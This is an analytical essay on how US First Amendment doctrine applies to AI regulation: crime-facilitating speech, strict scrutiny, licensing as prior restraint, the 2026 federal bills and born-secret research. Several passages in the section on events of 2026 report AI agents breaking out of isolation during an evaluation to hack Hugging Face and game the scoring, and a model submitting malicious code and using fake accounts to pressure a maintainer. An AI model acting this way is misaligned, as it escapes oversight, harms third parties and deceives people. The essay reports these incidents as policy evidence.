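Speech integral to a crime, such as a robber's demand note or an offer to sell stolen card numbers, comes closer. Helping a criminal with words can also qualify, but usually only if the helper intends the crime. In *United States v. Hansen* (2023), the Court upheld a statute against encouraging illegal immigration by reading it to cover only intentionally soliciting or facilitating particular unlawful acts.

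In 1993 a contract killer in Maryland murdered three people after consulting *Hit Man*, a murder manual published by Paladin Press. The victims' relatives sued Paladin, and in *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997) the Fourth Circuit held that the First Amendment did not block the case. But Paladin had conceded, for the purposes of its motion, that it intended the book to help would-be murderers, and few publishers would concede that. State of mind also matters under a 1999 federal statute, which makes it a crime to teach someone how to make a bomb or a weapon of mass destruction if the teacher intends the lesson to serve a violent federal crime, or knows that the particular learner intends to use it for one.

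Beyond such cases, Volokh says that whether the First Amendment protects crime-facilitating speech is a difficult and unresolved question. If courts allow liability for publishers who knowingly distribute such information, he thinks AI companies might face it too. He considers liability for mere negligence unlikely, because lower courts have been sceptical of it when a third party does the physical harm. If the law required a purpose of promoting crime, a company would be liable only if the responsible employees wanted their software to help criminals.

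These rules don't fit a general-purpose model well, because its developer has usually trained it to refuse harmful requests and rarely knows who is asking or why. The exceptions fit some unusual cases better. A company that trains a model to write malware and advertises it to fraudsters is in much the same position as Paladin. A company whose staff read a flagged conversation, learn that the user plans a poisoning and leave the account open may have the knowledge that the 1999 statute requires. If only the model has processed the conversation, a court would have to decide whether that counts as knowledge on the company's part.

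The usual First Amendment exceptions allow the state to punish someone for helping with a crime, but a rule that makes a model refuse everyone also blocks the answer for a vaccine researcher. The defence of SB 1047 in Lawfare is therefore too confident in claiming that the capabilities the bill targeted would almost certainly fall under an exception, either as speech integral to crime or as material support to foreign terrorists.

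### What *Holder* allows

In *Holder*, the Court treated the challengers' teaching as speech, applied a demanding standard of review and still upheld the law by six votes to three. Because the law survived that review without the usual kind of exception to First Amendment protection, *Holder* is the most useful precedent for a legislature that wants to restrict what a model tells people.

The material-support statute's wording would also appeal to someone drafting an AI law. According to Chesney's *The Supreme Court, Material Support, and the Lasting Impact of Holder*, the statute defines "training" as teaching a specific skill, as opposed to general knowledge, and "expert advice or assistance" as advice derived from specialised knowledge. A similar line would separate a working laboratory protocol from a textbook chapter on how a disease spreads.

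The Court required little proof. It relied on Congress's finding that any contribution to such groups helps their terrorism, on a State Department affidavit, and on its own reasoning that help with peaceful work frees resources for violence and makes a group look legitimate. It said that a government trying to prevent attacks need not "conclusively link all the pieces in the puzzle". Justice Stephen Breyer, in dissent, objected that the government had offered no empirical evidence that lessons in petitioning the United Nations would lead to violence.

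An AI refusal rule would be easier to defend than the *Holder* statute in one respect, because instructions for a weapon lead to deaths much more directly than lessons in international law. But it would be harder to defend in another, because it applies to every user. The statute reached only speech to, directed by or coordinated with groups that the speaker knew to be terrorist, and people remained free to praise those groups independently. The closest AI equivalent, a ban on knowingly giving a designated terrorist group access to a frontier model, would probably survive, but it would not address the unknown amateur whom legislators also fear.

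In *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court described *Holder* as the only First Amendment case in which it has held that a law triggered strict scrutiny and passed, and called the decision's deference to the executive unusual. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project*, an edited version of the opinions for students, Gillman, Graber and Whittington ask whether the result would have been the same before September 11, 2001. A similar question applies to AI safety laws, because judges are most likely to defer to a legislature's fears after the kind of catastrophe those laws are supposed to prevent.

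### How much proof courts demand

California lost *Brown* largely because its evidence was weak. It relied on psychologists' findings of a correlation between violent video games and aggression in children. In one study, children who had just played a violent game were more likely to complete "explo_e" as "explode" than as "explore". The main researcher admitted that the effects were about the same size as those of television violence, and that Bugs Bunny cartoons produced them too. California conceded that it could not show a direct causal link to harm, and asked the Supreme Court to defer to the legislature's prediction. The majority replied that such deference applied to content-neutral laws. Under strict scrutiny, the state bears the risk of uncertainty, so ambiguous evidence is not enough.

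The majority also asked why California had singled out games but not cartoons. A court could ask the same about a law on chatbots if search engines and library books provide the same instructions. The state would need to show that the model gives help those sources don't, perhaps by correcting a user's mistakes or adapting a method to the equipment at hand.

In *TikTok*, by contrast, the government won without showing that the harm had occurred. It feared that China would obtain data on 170 million American users and use it for blackmail or espionage. TikTok replied that this was unlikely because China had better ways to get the information. The Supreme Court gave "substantial deference" to Congress's prediction. It accepted that China might use TikTok in this way, even if it had not done so yet, because the record showed a long Chinese effort to collect data on Americans. It also deferred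 to Congress's rejection of milder measures, such as disclosure requirements and limits on data sharing.

Whether a rule is content-based or content-neutral therefore also determines how much evidence a state needs. A rule on the security of weights could rest on a reasonable forecast, while a ban on certain answers would need proof much closer to what California lacked. The exception would be if the government could persuade a court to follow *Holder*.

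In both *Holder* and *TikTok*, the Court deferred to Congress and the executive on national security and foreign affairs. States have passed the main American laws on frontier models, but they cannot claim the same expertise and would find it hard to win similar deference. Their best substitute is technical evidence that a judge can check. Congress would win deference more easily, particularly for a rule about theft by foreign governments.

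The government's reasons matter as well as its evidence. In addition to its concerns about data collection, the government had argued that China might secretly manipulate what TikTok showed people. The Court did not decide whether that reason depended on content, because it found that Congress would have passed the law to protect data alone. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the result, wrote that one person's covert manipulation is another's "editorial discretion". If a legislature defended an AI law partly by citing misinformation or political bias, challengers could argue that the law depends on content. The law would be safer if the reports and hearings behind it showed that the danger of theft or intrusion was reason enough to pass it.

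### How far *Paxton* extends intermediate scrutiny

A state could also use *Paxton*, the Texas age-check case, to argue for intermediate scrutiny. The Supreme Court called the burden on adults incidental because checking age is an ordinary way to keep sexual material from children, and adults have no right to avoid the check. It compared this burden to the one that the law against destroying draft cards placed on O'Brien's protest.

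Suppose a state required a model to confirm that a user works at a registered laboratory before it gave detailed help with dangerous pathogens. The state could argue that would-be poisoners have no right to that help and that the burden on scientists is incidental. The first claim is weak. Courts have long held that some sexual material is unprotected for minors, but they have recognised no similar class of people for whom technical information is unprotected. At most, the cases on aiding crime let the state punish someone who shares information knowing or intending that a particular recipient will misuse it.

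Barthold insists that *Paxton* applies only to material that is obscene for minors, and an American Civil Liberties Union lawyer who represented the challengers takes the same view in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025). This is probably the better reading, because the opinion relies so heavily on the history of obscenity law. But the opinion's comparison with *O'Brien* is more general, and a court that wanted to extend the ruling could rely on it.

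The majority's reasons for avoiding strict scrutiny may matter more than its holding. It worried that the test would endanger traditional age checks in shops, and said that strict scrutiny works only if nearly every law subjected to it fails. Justice Elena Kagan replied that the Texas law burdened protected speech because of its content, which in her view was enough to require strict scrutiny ("Case closed", quoted in Howe (2025), *Court allows Texas' law on age-verification for pornography sites*). The ruling suggests that a majority of the current Court will look for a milder test when it considers a law legitimate. It also makes the outlook worse for any AI rule that does receive strict scrutiny, since no tradition supports such rules.

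### What the events of 2026 add to the record

Sponsors of the first frontier-model bills had to rely largely on forecasts. Legislatures can now cite incidents, but those incidents support some kinds of rules much better than others.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main aim seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored. Because the intrusion happened to a real company, it is strong evidence of an "actual problem", the phrase from *Brown*. It would support rules on how developers isolate and monitor agents during tests.

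The incident is much weaker support for a restriction on speech. Nobody was harmed by reading what the agents wrote, and no member of the public caused the break-in by asking a chatbot how to hack. It also took place during a developer's own evaluation, so a ban on releasing the model would not have prevented it. The incident shows that models can carry out serious intrusions, but a state that wanted to stop chatbots from explaining intrusion techniques would still have to show that the explanations help people commit crimes.

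In April, Anthropic limited its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organisations so that they could secure their software, citing a leap in the model's hacking ability. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence in June. It found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but could not tell how much the model helped in practice with finding them. A state could use Anthropic's decision to show that a developer with a strong commercial reason to sell a model considered general release too risky. But a private company chose this restriction, so it does not establish that the government could have ordered it.

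Challengers could use the same episode. In *Brown*, the Court counted the video-game industry's voluntary rating system against California because it left only a modest gap for the law to fill. Anthropic's restraint might count against a state in the same way, although the state could reply that Anthropic's competitors had made no such promise. In June, Anthropic also released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Under strict scrutiny, a challenger would point to those safeguards as a less restrictive alternative to a ban. The state would then have to show that they fail too often or that some developers won't adopt them. If a dangerous ability is only months ahead of the trend, the evidence is stronger for a delay that gives defenders time to repair their software than for a permanent ban.

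A controlled trial would be the most useful additional evidence for a rule about a model's answers. Researchers could give novices a harmless laboratory task that requires the same skills as a dangerous one, and randomly assign them to use a frontier model, an older open-weight model or an ordinary search engine. If the frontier group did much better, the state would have the causal evidence that California lacked and could answer the question about library books. If the older model helped just as much, a rule limited to frontier models would look poorly targeted. The trial would not show how many people want to make a weapon, but a court might accept expert judgment on that if the potential death toll was high enough.

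Publishing as much of this evidence as safety allows would also help. In *TikTok*, the justices relied only on the public record and set aside the government's classified evidence. Gorsuch accepted that the remedy fitted the problem partly because officials had spent years trying to negotiate a milder one. A legislature could likewise record which safeguards it considered, how they performed in tests and why it thought them inadequate.

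### When the output is an action

The agents that broke into Hugging Face produced text throughout. An agent is a model connected to software that executes the commands it writes and returns the results. A command to copy a file or to make a bank's computer transfer money is a string of characters, but it works without anyone understanding or believing it. Courts are therefore likely to treat such commands as conduct, as *Corley* did with a programmer's commands to a computer.

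The law already treats some human writing this way. A forged cheque consists of words and numbers, yet nobody thinks the ban on forgery has to survive strict scrutiny. A rule that forbade AI agents to enter computers without permission, or required a person to approve large payments, would apply regardless of the opinions the agent expressed. If the rule incidentally burdened expression, a court would probably use the *O'Brien* test.

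Even Barthold, who would protect nearly all outputs, allows that AI agents might become so remote from human input that nobody's editorial rights are involved. He still claims a right to read what agents write to one another on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. That claim is fair for a public website, but it doesn't give anyone a right to have agents exchange messages inside a closed evaluation. A rule requiring developers to isolate agents during tests would therefore raise little First Amendment difficulty.

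The line between conduct and speech is less clear when an agent acts by addressing people. In another test in July 2026, according to the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute reported no resulting harm. Submitting the code looks like an attempted break-in, but the pressure could work only if a person read the messages. A state could probably punish the use of false identities to get malicious code accepted, either as fraud or as part of the intrusion. It would have much more trouble defending a general ban on agents that try to persuade people, because the ban would also cover an agent that a campaigner had told to write to voters.

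The law can also treat the same text differently depending on how it is used. If an agent runs a model-written script that breaks into a server, a law against the intrusion regulates an action. But a law against a chatbot showing that script to a security student who wants to understand the flaw regulates what the student may read. A state can therefore limit an agent's permissions, spending and access to other computers on fairly ordinary evidence. To stop a chatbot from explaining the same attack, the state would probably need proof that the explanation makes crime more likely.

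## Licences and government approval before release

A rule that forbids releasing a model without a licence holds back all of its answers, on tax law as well as pathogens, until an official decides, whereas a ban on explaining one kind of attack restricts only those explanations. If a court finds that the First Amendment covers the model's answers, it will ask who decides, by what standard and how quickly, as well as whether the danger is real.

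### Why courts distrust permission more than punishment

Courts accept laws that punish unprotected speech after its release far more readily than laws that require review beforehand, even when both target the same speech. For example, the First Amendment does not protect obscene films, but a state that wants to keep them out of cinemas will find it much easier to defend prosecuting cinemas that show them than making every cinema submit every film to a board first.

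A prosecutor has to choose a film, bring a case and convince a jury, and by then the public has usually had a chance to see it. A licensing board examines every film, including the great majority that no prosecutor would bother with. It can refuse permission without a trial, and it loses nothing by delaying. People are also more likely to blame its members for passing a bad film than for stopping a good one. William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century English jurist, thought press freedom meant only the absence of "previous restraints", so the government could still punish people for what they had published. American law also limits punishment after publication, but it still limits requirements for prior permission more strictly.

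Supporters of AI licences can reply that punishment afterwards does little good if the harm is an epidemic and nobody can recall the file that made it possible. That is a good reason to want a licence, but it doesn't make officials less likely to abuse the power to grant one, so courts look closely at the licensing procedure.

### Film censors, newspaper racks and park permits

Ronald Freedman ran a cinema in Baltimore and showed a film without first submitting it to Maryland's board of censors. The state conceded that the board would have approved it. The Supreme Court still reversed his conviction, in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), because the procedure was unfair to anyone the board refused. The cinema had to start a court case itself and prove that its film was lawful, and it could not show the film in the meantime, however long that took. The Court said that a system of film censorship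 must include these safeguards:

- The censor has to prove that the film is unprotected.
- Within a short, fixed period, the censor must grant the licence or go to court to stop the film.
- Any ban before the court rules can only preserve the existing situation, for the shortest fixed period that a sound decision needs.
- The court has to decide promptly.

Justice William Brennan wrote that a censor's business is to censor, so a censorship board may be less responsive to free speech than a court. He also worried that a cinema might have too little at stake in any one film to pay for a long case, and would show something else instead.

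The Court later relaxed these requirements for some licences. In *FW/PBS v. City of Dallas* (1990), a case about sexually oriented businesses, three justices said that the city did not have to go to court or carry the burden of proof, because its officials were not judging particular films and a business that needed a licence to open had a strong incentive to sue. Three others would have kept all the requirements. All six agreed that the city must decide by a deadline and that applicants must have prompt access to a court.

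In *City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer* (1988), the Court struck down, by four votes to three, provisions that gave a mayor broad discretion over permits for newspaper racks. The *Plain Dealer*, a Cleveland newspaper, wanted to put coin-operated racks on public property in the suburb of Lakewood. An ordinance let the mayor refuse a permit for any stated reason, or attach any terms the mayor thought necessary and reasonable. The Court reasoned that without standards for judging a refusal, a newspaper could not show that the mayor was punishing it for criticism, and its editors might soften their coverage to be safe. The newspaper also had to apply every year, so the mayor could look back at what it had printed.

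*Lakewood* allows a challenger to attack such a law without applying for a permit, but only if the licence is closely enough connected to expression to create a real threat of censorship. An ordinary building-permit law usually poses no such threat, even though a newspaper needs a building. A licence to release a chatbot seems closer to the permit for newspaper racks in *Lakewood*. A developer that has to apply for each new model also faces the same kind of risk as the newspaper in that case, because officials could hold an earlier model's political answers against the next one.

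Courts review permit rules less strictly when the rules don't depend on what people say. Chicago required a permit for park events with more than 50 people. A group planning rallies to legalise marijuana objected that the city's procedure lacked the *Freedman* safeguards. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), a unanimous Court held that the city didn't need them because the rule was content-neutral. Officials could refuse a permit only on listed grounds, such as damage to the park or a clash with another event. They had 14 days to decide, could take 14 more, and had to explain a refusal in writing. The Court still required standards clear enough to guide officials and allow judges to review their decisions.

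### What Mark and Scher would license

Mark and Scher would have the government control three steps: training a frontier model, publishing its weights, and offering access through an API, which lets other software use the model on the developer's servers. A company would have to present a safety case, a documented argument that the model will be safe enough, before starting development. They borrow parts of the scheme from three agencies. The Federal Aviation Administration certifies an aircraft's design and separately approves the manufacture of copies. The Food and Drug Administration follows a drug from laboratory studies through trials to monitoring after it goes on sale, so it can catch problems early. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires separate permission to build a reactor and to operate it, and requires features that prevent accidents. For AI, the equivalent would be measures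 that isolate a model and stop anyone from copying its weights out.

Mark and Scher classify this scheme as an administrative prior restraint and think it can survive if the statute sets clear standards, requires a prompt decision, provides for judicial review and makes the government justify any refusal. They add that a content-neutral scheme would need no procedural safeguards. That overstates *Thomas*, which excused Chicago from the *Freedman* procedure but still required standards and judicial review.

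Mark and Scher consider safety tests that examine a model's text the part of the scheme most vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge. A developer may have to filter a model's answers by topic to pass, which a court could well treat as regulation of content. Critics could also argue that a test aimed at one danger will change what a model says about other things. Mark and Scher cite an experiment by Jan Betley and colleagues, who trained models to write insecure code and found that some became malicious and deceptive in conversations unrelated to code. Safety training can also worsen a model's political biases.

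They answer that such side effects are not the purpose of the tests, and that developers will probably learn to reduce them. They contrast this with DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model that declines to discuss the Tiananmen Square protests. The contrast fairly describes a difference in motive, but in *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a law that is content-based on its face is subject to strict scrutiny even if the motive behind it is good.

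In case a court does apply strict scrutiny, Mark and Scher advise legislators to define the risks precisely, perhaps starting from the thresholds in OpenAI's and Anthropic's own safety policies. They would rely on *Holder*, a terrorism case in which the government did not have to prove that an attack was imminent. They expect judges to be more persuaded by the danger of biological weapons than by that of losing control over a model, which may seem too abstract.

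Much of Mark and Scher's remaining advice is about administrative law. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court required clear authorisation from Congress before an agency decides a question of great economic or political importance. Mark and Scher conclude that no existing agency has the authority to license frontier models, and that the Defense Production Act, which presidents use to secure supplies for national defence, is a weak substitute. They want Congress to grant the power expressly, exempt some of the agency's rules from White House review to save time, and specify when a developer becomes legally entitled to develop or release a model. They also want the agency to revise its criteria often, because AI changes faster than ordinary rule-making. That is risky under *Lakewood*, because officials who can change the criteria at any time have nearly as much discretion as the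 mayor in that case. An agency could reduce the risk by publishing each change and applying it only to later applications.

Mark and Scher also place the burden of proof on both sides. They say that companies must demonstrate safety before they get permission, as makers of drugs and aircraft do, but that the government must justify a refusal. If the evidence about a model is inconclusive, the side with the burden loses, so a statute has to specify which side that is. It could require the developer to hand over its test results and describe its safeguards, and then require the agency to show from that record that the model crosses a defined threshold of danger.

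Good procedure alone would not make every licensing rule constitutional. The *Freedman* safeguards keep a censor within a category of speech that the state may already ban, but a general-purpose model's help with a pathogen usually falls outside the existing categories. Even a quick and fair licensing office would be enforcing a content-based ban if it refused to approve models because they give such help, and that ban would have to pass strict scrutiny.

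### A printing press, a book, a drug or an aircraft

Opponents of licensing can compare a model to a printing press. A press has no message of its own, but a law requiring official approval for every new press would bring back the English system that the First Amendment's framers rejected. Modern courts also protect the materials used in publishing. In *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a tax on ink and paper that applied regardless of what the newspapers printed, partly because an exemption left only a few large newspapers paying it. A licensing threshold based on computation also singles out a few large companies, although a legislature could answer that those companies make the models with the most dangerous abilities.

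Licensing a language model would resemble licensing a book in that the examiner would be reading. Unlike an inspector of printing presses, who looks at machinery, someone testing a model reads samples of what it writes and may refuse permission because of them.

These analogies correctly show that requiring approval before release makes the public wait for a model's lawful answers and gives officials leverage over what it says. An official who can delay a product worth billions can also hint that a different tone on immigration would help, and the company has good reason to agree quietly. But the analogies overlook that a publisher can read a book before printing it, whereas developers learn what a model can do by testing it, and sometimes only after release. Unlike a printing press, a model may also be able to break into a computer on its own.

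Supporters of licensing prefer to compare a model to a drug or an aircraft. The maker of a new drug cannot predict all its effects from its formula, so the law requires trials, and a mistake can hurt people who had no say in it. Licensing rules also apply to some activities that consist largely of words. One software case that Mark and Scher cite is *CFTC v. Vartuli* (2000), in which the Second Circuit upheld a registration requirement for the seller of a program that gave customers buy and sell signals. Customers were supposed to follow the signals without using their own judgment, so the signals were more like commands than advice. An AI agent's text is similarly like a command when it goes straight to software that executes it.

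The comparison with drug approval fits AI agents and the hidden abilities that testing might reveal, but it fits a chatbot's explanations much less well. A pill acts on the body whether or not the patient has read the leaflet, and the FDA can measure its effect without judging an idea. Refusing to approve a general-purpose model also withholds answers on every subject it covers, which is far broader than withholding one treatment.

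A cinema at the time of Freedman may be a better comparison than any of these. Its owner had to satisfy fire inspectors about the building and censors about each film. Either could prevent a showing, but only the censors' power raised a serious First Amendment problem. Approval of a frontier model could likewise have separate parts. Checking whether thieves could copy the weights, or whether the developer can shut down a runaway agent, is like a fire inspection, while reviewing the model's answers is like film censorship. If a statute required a separate permission for each part, with its own standards, a court could strike down the review of answers and leave the security checks in force.

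### The federal bills in December 2026

Three proposals in Congress would create a Commerce Department regulator to evaluate advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, add that none would override stronger state laws. None has passed. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Unless the proposals pass before the new Congress meets in January, they will lapse and need to be reintroduced.

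The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Senator Adam Schiff announced it on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. It is the only one of the three that Hashim and colleagues call a full licensing regime, and they think it would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current practice. That could be a constitutional improvement, because published standards limit officials' discretion and the administration had still not published its framework in October. The current practice cannot be defended on the ground that it is informal. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission had no power to ban books and only sent distributors notices about "objectionable" ones, but the Supreme Court treated its work as a system of prior restraint.

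The MONITOR Act needs the *Freedman* safeguards more than the other two proposals do because it makes approval a condition of release. Its prospects in court would depend on the ground for refusing approval, how long the agency has to decide, what happens if it misses the deadline, and whether the agency or the developer has to go to court.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Hashim and colleagues report that most of its measures would take 18 months to start. The draft's power to stop a model is narrower than a licensing requirement. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Jacobs's office, describes emergency authority over models that pose "a serious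 and immediate danger". A developer could reasonably use that wording to contest a speculative order, since a danger several years away is not immediate. The announcement promises "due process" but gives no deadline or appeal route.

Limits on how fast capabilities grow are harder to classify. A cap on computation would avoid the problem of regulating content, but a cap based on how well a model answers biology questions would raise it.

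Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July, with Lori Trahan, a Democrat, among the sponsors. The bill was referred to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). The July version would have stopped states from imposing new duties of their own on several aspects of catastrophic risk. In *Policy can still work on short timelines*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report that Trahan's November revision instead sets a federal minimum and adds a category of catastrophic risk for AI that improves itself. They describe the revised bill as the least prescriptive of three bills.

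Under the July version, developers need no approval, but the Secretary of Commerce can suspend a model's development, release or internal use. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office sets out the detailed procedure for suspension, which the table compares with *Freedman*.

| Question | *Freedman* | FRONTIER Act, July version |
|---|---|---|
| What happens if officials do nothing? | They may not: within a short, fixed period they must grant the licence or go to court | The developer may release the model |
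| What must the government show? | That the film is unprotected | An "imminent catastrophic risk", with a written finding for a final order |
| How long can a ban last before a court rules? | The shortest fixed period that a sound decision needs | 45 days for a provisional order, then 90 for a final one, renewable on a fresh finding |
| Who has to go to court? | The censor | The developer, after which either side can appeal to the D.C. Circuit |
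| Who has the burden of proof? | The censor | The Secretary, at an administrative hearing |

The procedure is much better than Maryland's. Each order must state its basis and the conditions for lifting it, and the Secretary must lift it once the developer meets those conditions. But the developer has to ask for the hearing and then sue. Trahan's office calls the hearing "expedited" but gives no deadline for it or for the court's ruling. If a final order immediately followed a provisional one, a model could be off the market for 135 days before the Secretary needed a new finding.

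The definitions are carefully drafted in some places and loosely in others. The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It defines a catastrophic risk as "a foreseeable and material risk" that such a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with certain weapons, serious misconduct by a model without meaningful human oversight, or escape from human control. The definition excludes information "otherwise publicly accessible in a substantially similar form" from a source other than an AI model, which answers the objection about library books. For weapons, though, the Secretary's decision still depends partly on the information the model provides, so that part of the law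 looks content-based, unlike the parts on misconduct and escape.

The word "imminent" narrows the bill less than it appears to. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk need only be foreseeable, so a present risk of a disaster ten years away fits the definition. A court might read the definition more narrowly to avoid a constitutional problem, but Congress could settle the question by requiring that the *harm* be likely within a stated time.

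*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Reuters report in September that Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating over another bill, which would let the government block models and let companies challenge those decisions in federal court. They had not yet published any text. Access to a court is necessary, but if the company has to bring the case while its model stays blocked, the arrangement resembles Maryland's.

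### What a review period costs

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026 (Irwin, 2026, *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*), and GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, a little over ten weeks later. A developer that finished a new model every 75 days and needed a licence for each would apply about five times a year.

If every review takes 60 days, the developer can still release a model every 75 days, because it can work on the next one while it waits. But each model arrives 60 days late, so the public cannot use the developer's newest finished model for 60 of every 75 days, or 80 per cent of the time. With a 30-day review, the figure falls to 40 per cent. With a 90-day review, the public can never use the newest model, because the developer finishes the next one on day 75, before the review ends.

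Queues lengthen the delay before release. Suppose a developer finishes a new model every 75 days, and the agency takes 90 days for each review and can handle only one of the developer's models at a time. The second model waits 15 days for its review to begin, and each later model waits 15 days longer than the one before. The fifth gets its decision 150 days after the developer finished it. A statute that limits the length of a review therefore has to start the clock when the developer applies, because a limit that starts when an official opens the file doesn't cover time spent in the queue.

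A refusal causes a longer delay. Say the agency refuses a model on day 60 and a court takes 120 days to overturn the decision. The developer wins on day 180, by which time it has finished two newer models. It may still sue if the same objection would block those as well. If the objection concerns only one feature, removing that feature will usually be cheaper than suing, even if the refusal was unlawful. Brennan had the same worry about cinemas, and it weakens the assumption in *FW/PBS* that an applicant will always have reason to sue.

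Now suppose the statute lets the developer release the model on day 60 unless the agency has gone to court, and requires the court to rule within 14 days. The developer will have an answer by day 74, one day before it finishes the next model. The agency can no longer block a release by delaying, so it has to decide which models are worth a court case. Merger law is similar. Companies planning a large merger notify the government and wait, usually for 30 days, and may then go ahead unless the authorities ask for more information or sue. By contrast, a drug does not become legal to sell when the FDA misses a target date.

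Under automatic approval, an agency that is still unsure on day 59 may go to court as a precaution or ask the developer for more documents to pause the deadline, so the statute should allow only one extension, of a fixed length. Automatic approval also doesn't fix a vague standard, since a mayor who had to decide within a week could still favour friendly newspapers.

For safety, the worst outcome is that an understaffed agency misses its deadline and a dangerous model is released by default. The severity depends on the form of release. If the developer keeps the weights on its own servers, an emergency order can still cut off access the next day, but not once the developer has published them. Congress would therefore have good reason to set a short deadline with automatic approval for access through a developer's servers, and to allow more time for open-weight releases, where a mistake can't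 be undone and the developer's claim that the release is speech is weaker.

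## Restrictions on publishing research, algorithms and weights

A licensing law is written on the assumption that most models will eventually be approved, while a publication ban is meant to keep some material secret, either from everyone or from foreigners. A court's analysis of a ban would depend heavily on what it covers, because a research paper is plainly speech, human-readable code usually is, and weights may well not be. Proposals for AI secrecy are often modeled on nuclear secrecy, a system that only one American court has directly tested against the First Amendment.

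### The Pentagon Papers

In June 1971 the *New York Times* began publishing a classified Defense Department history of American decisions about Vietnam, and the Justice Department sued to stop it. In *New York Times v. United States* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled six to three that the *Times* and the *Washington Post* could continue publishing. In a brief joint opinion, the Court said little more than that the government had not overcome the heavy presumption against prior restraints. Each justice also wrote a separate opinion.

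Justice Potter Stewart, joined by Justice Byron White, would have allowed an injunction only if publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country. Mark and Scher quote that phrase as the Court's own standard, but only those two justices endorsed it. Several justices also stressed that Congress had not authorised such injunctions, which left open how the Court would rule if it did. Congress had already authorised them for information about nuclear weapons.

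### The hydrogen bomb article

In February 1979 the freelance writer Howard Morland finished an article on how a hydrogen bomb works for *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin. He wanted to show that official secrecy about the bomb was futile and kept citizens out of a debate they had a right to join. The magazine sent the Department of Energy a copy to check the technical details. The department replied that much of the article was secret and offered to help rewrite those parts. The magazine refused, and the government sued.

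The government relied on the Atomic Energy Act, which defines "Restricted Data" as all data concerning the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, except data that officials have declassified. Information can meet this definition without being marked classified, so a private citizen's own idea can be secret from the moment they think of it. Lawyers call such information "born secret" or "born classified". *'Born Classified'* (Goodale 1979) explained during the case that the government had to show only that the article met the definition and that the magazine had reason to believe, as the statute required, that the data would injure the United States or help a foreign nation. The government did not have to show that anyone had leaked the information.

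Judge Robert Warren ruled for the government in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979). He accepted that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide, since building a hydrogen bomb takes a large industry and many scientists. But, relying partly on the physicist Hans Bethe, he found that it contained vital concepts missing from the public literature. He also found that it could help a medium-sized country develop a bomb faster. He saw no plausible reason the public needed the technical details to debate nuclear policy. He distinguished the Pentagon Papers because they were historical, the government had shown little risk beyond embarrassment, and no statute had covered them.

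Warren relied mainly on what he called the "disparity of risk". Wrongly stopping the article would seriously infringe the freedom of the press, but that could be corrected later, whereas wrongly allowing it might open the way to nuclear annihilation. He compared the article to reports of troop movements in wartime, which the Supreme Court had said in *Near v. Minnesota* (1931) a government could stop from being published. He still hoped to avoid a ruling and offered the two sides a panel of five mediators. When they did not agree, he issued a preliminary injunction, which to his knowledge was the first of its kind in the country's history.

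The magazine appealed, but no higher court decided the case. While the appeal was pending, a newspaper, the *Press Connection*, printed a letter that disclosed much of the same information, and the government dropped the case. According to *The H-Bomb Case*, the restraint had lasted six months and nineteen days. *The Progressive* ran the article as its cover story that November.

### How much the ruling is worth

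*Progressive* is a district judge's ruling, so it does not bind other judges, even in the same district. Mark and Scher give it slightly too much weight by saying only that it does not bind courts outside its original jurisdiction. The ruling was also preliminary, and the judge made it on written statements within three weeks of the lawsuit. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the born-secret rule is constitutional, and the rule remains in force mainly because hardly anyone has challenged it.

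Warren compared how bad each mistake would be but not how likely it was, so his reasoning gives the same result whether an article raises the risk of catastrophe by one in ten or one in a billion. A judge who applied it to AI could stop almost any paper whose critics believed that it brought superintelligence closer. Stewart's test prevents this because it requires the damage to be nearly certain as well as terrible. Warren said that he had met the test, but he read its requirement of "immediate" damage loosely, since a country would have needed years to turn Morland's article into a bomb.

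His point about technical detail is more useful. A law might remove quantities and laboratory steps from a paper but leave the author free to say that the danger exists and that the government is handling it badly. Such a law would still be a prior restraint, but it would damage public debate much less than a ban on the whole paper would.

### Classifying AI research

Mark and Scher examine a scheme modelled on the Atomic Energy Act. Congress would authorize certain agencies to classify AI research, including research by private companies and universities. Anyone who published the classified research would face much the same consequences as for publishing other classified information. Scientists could release their findings once the government had declassified them.

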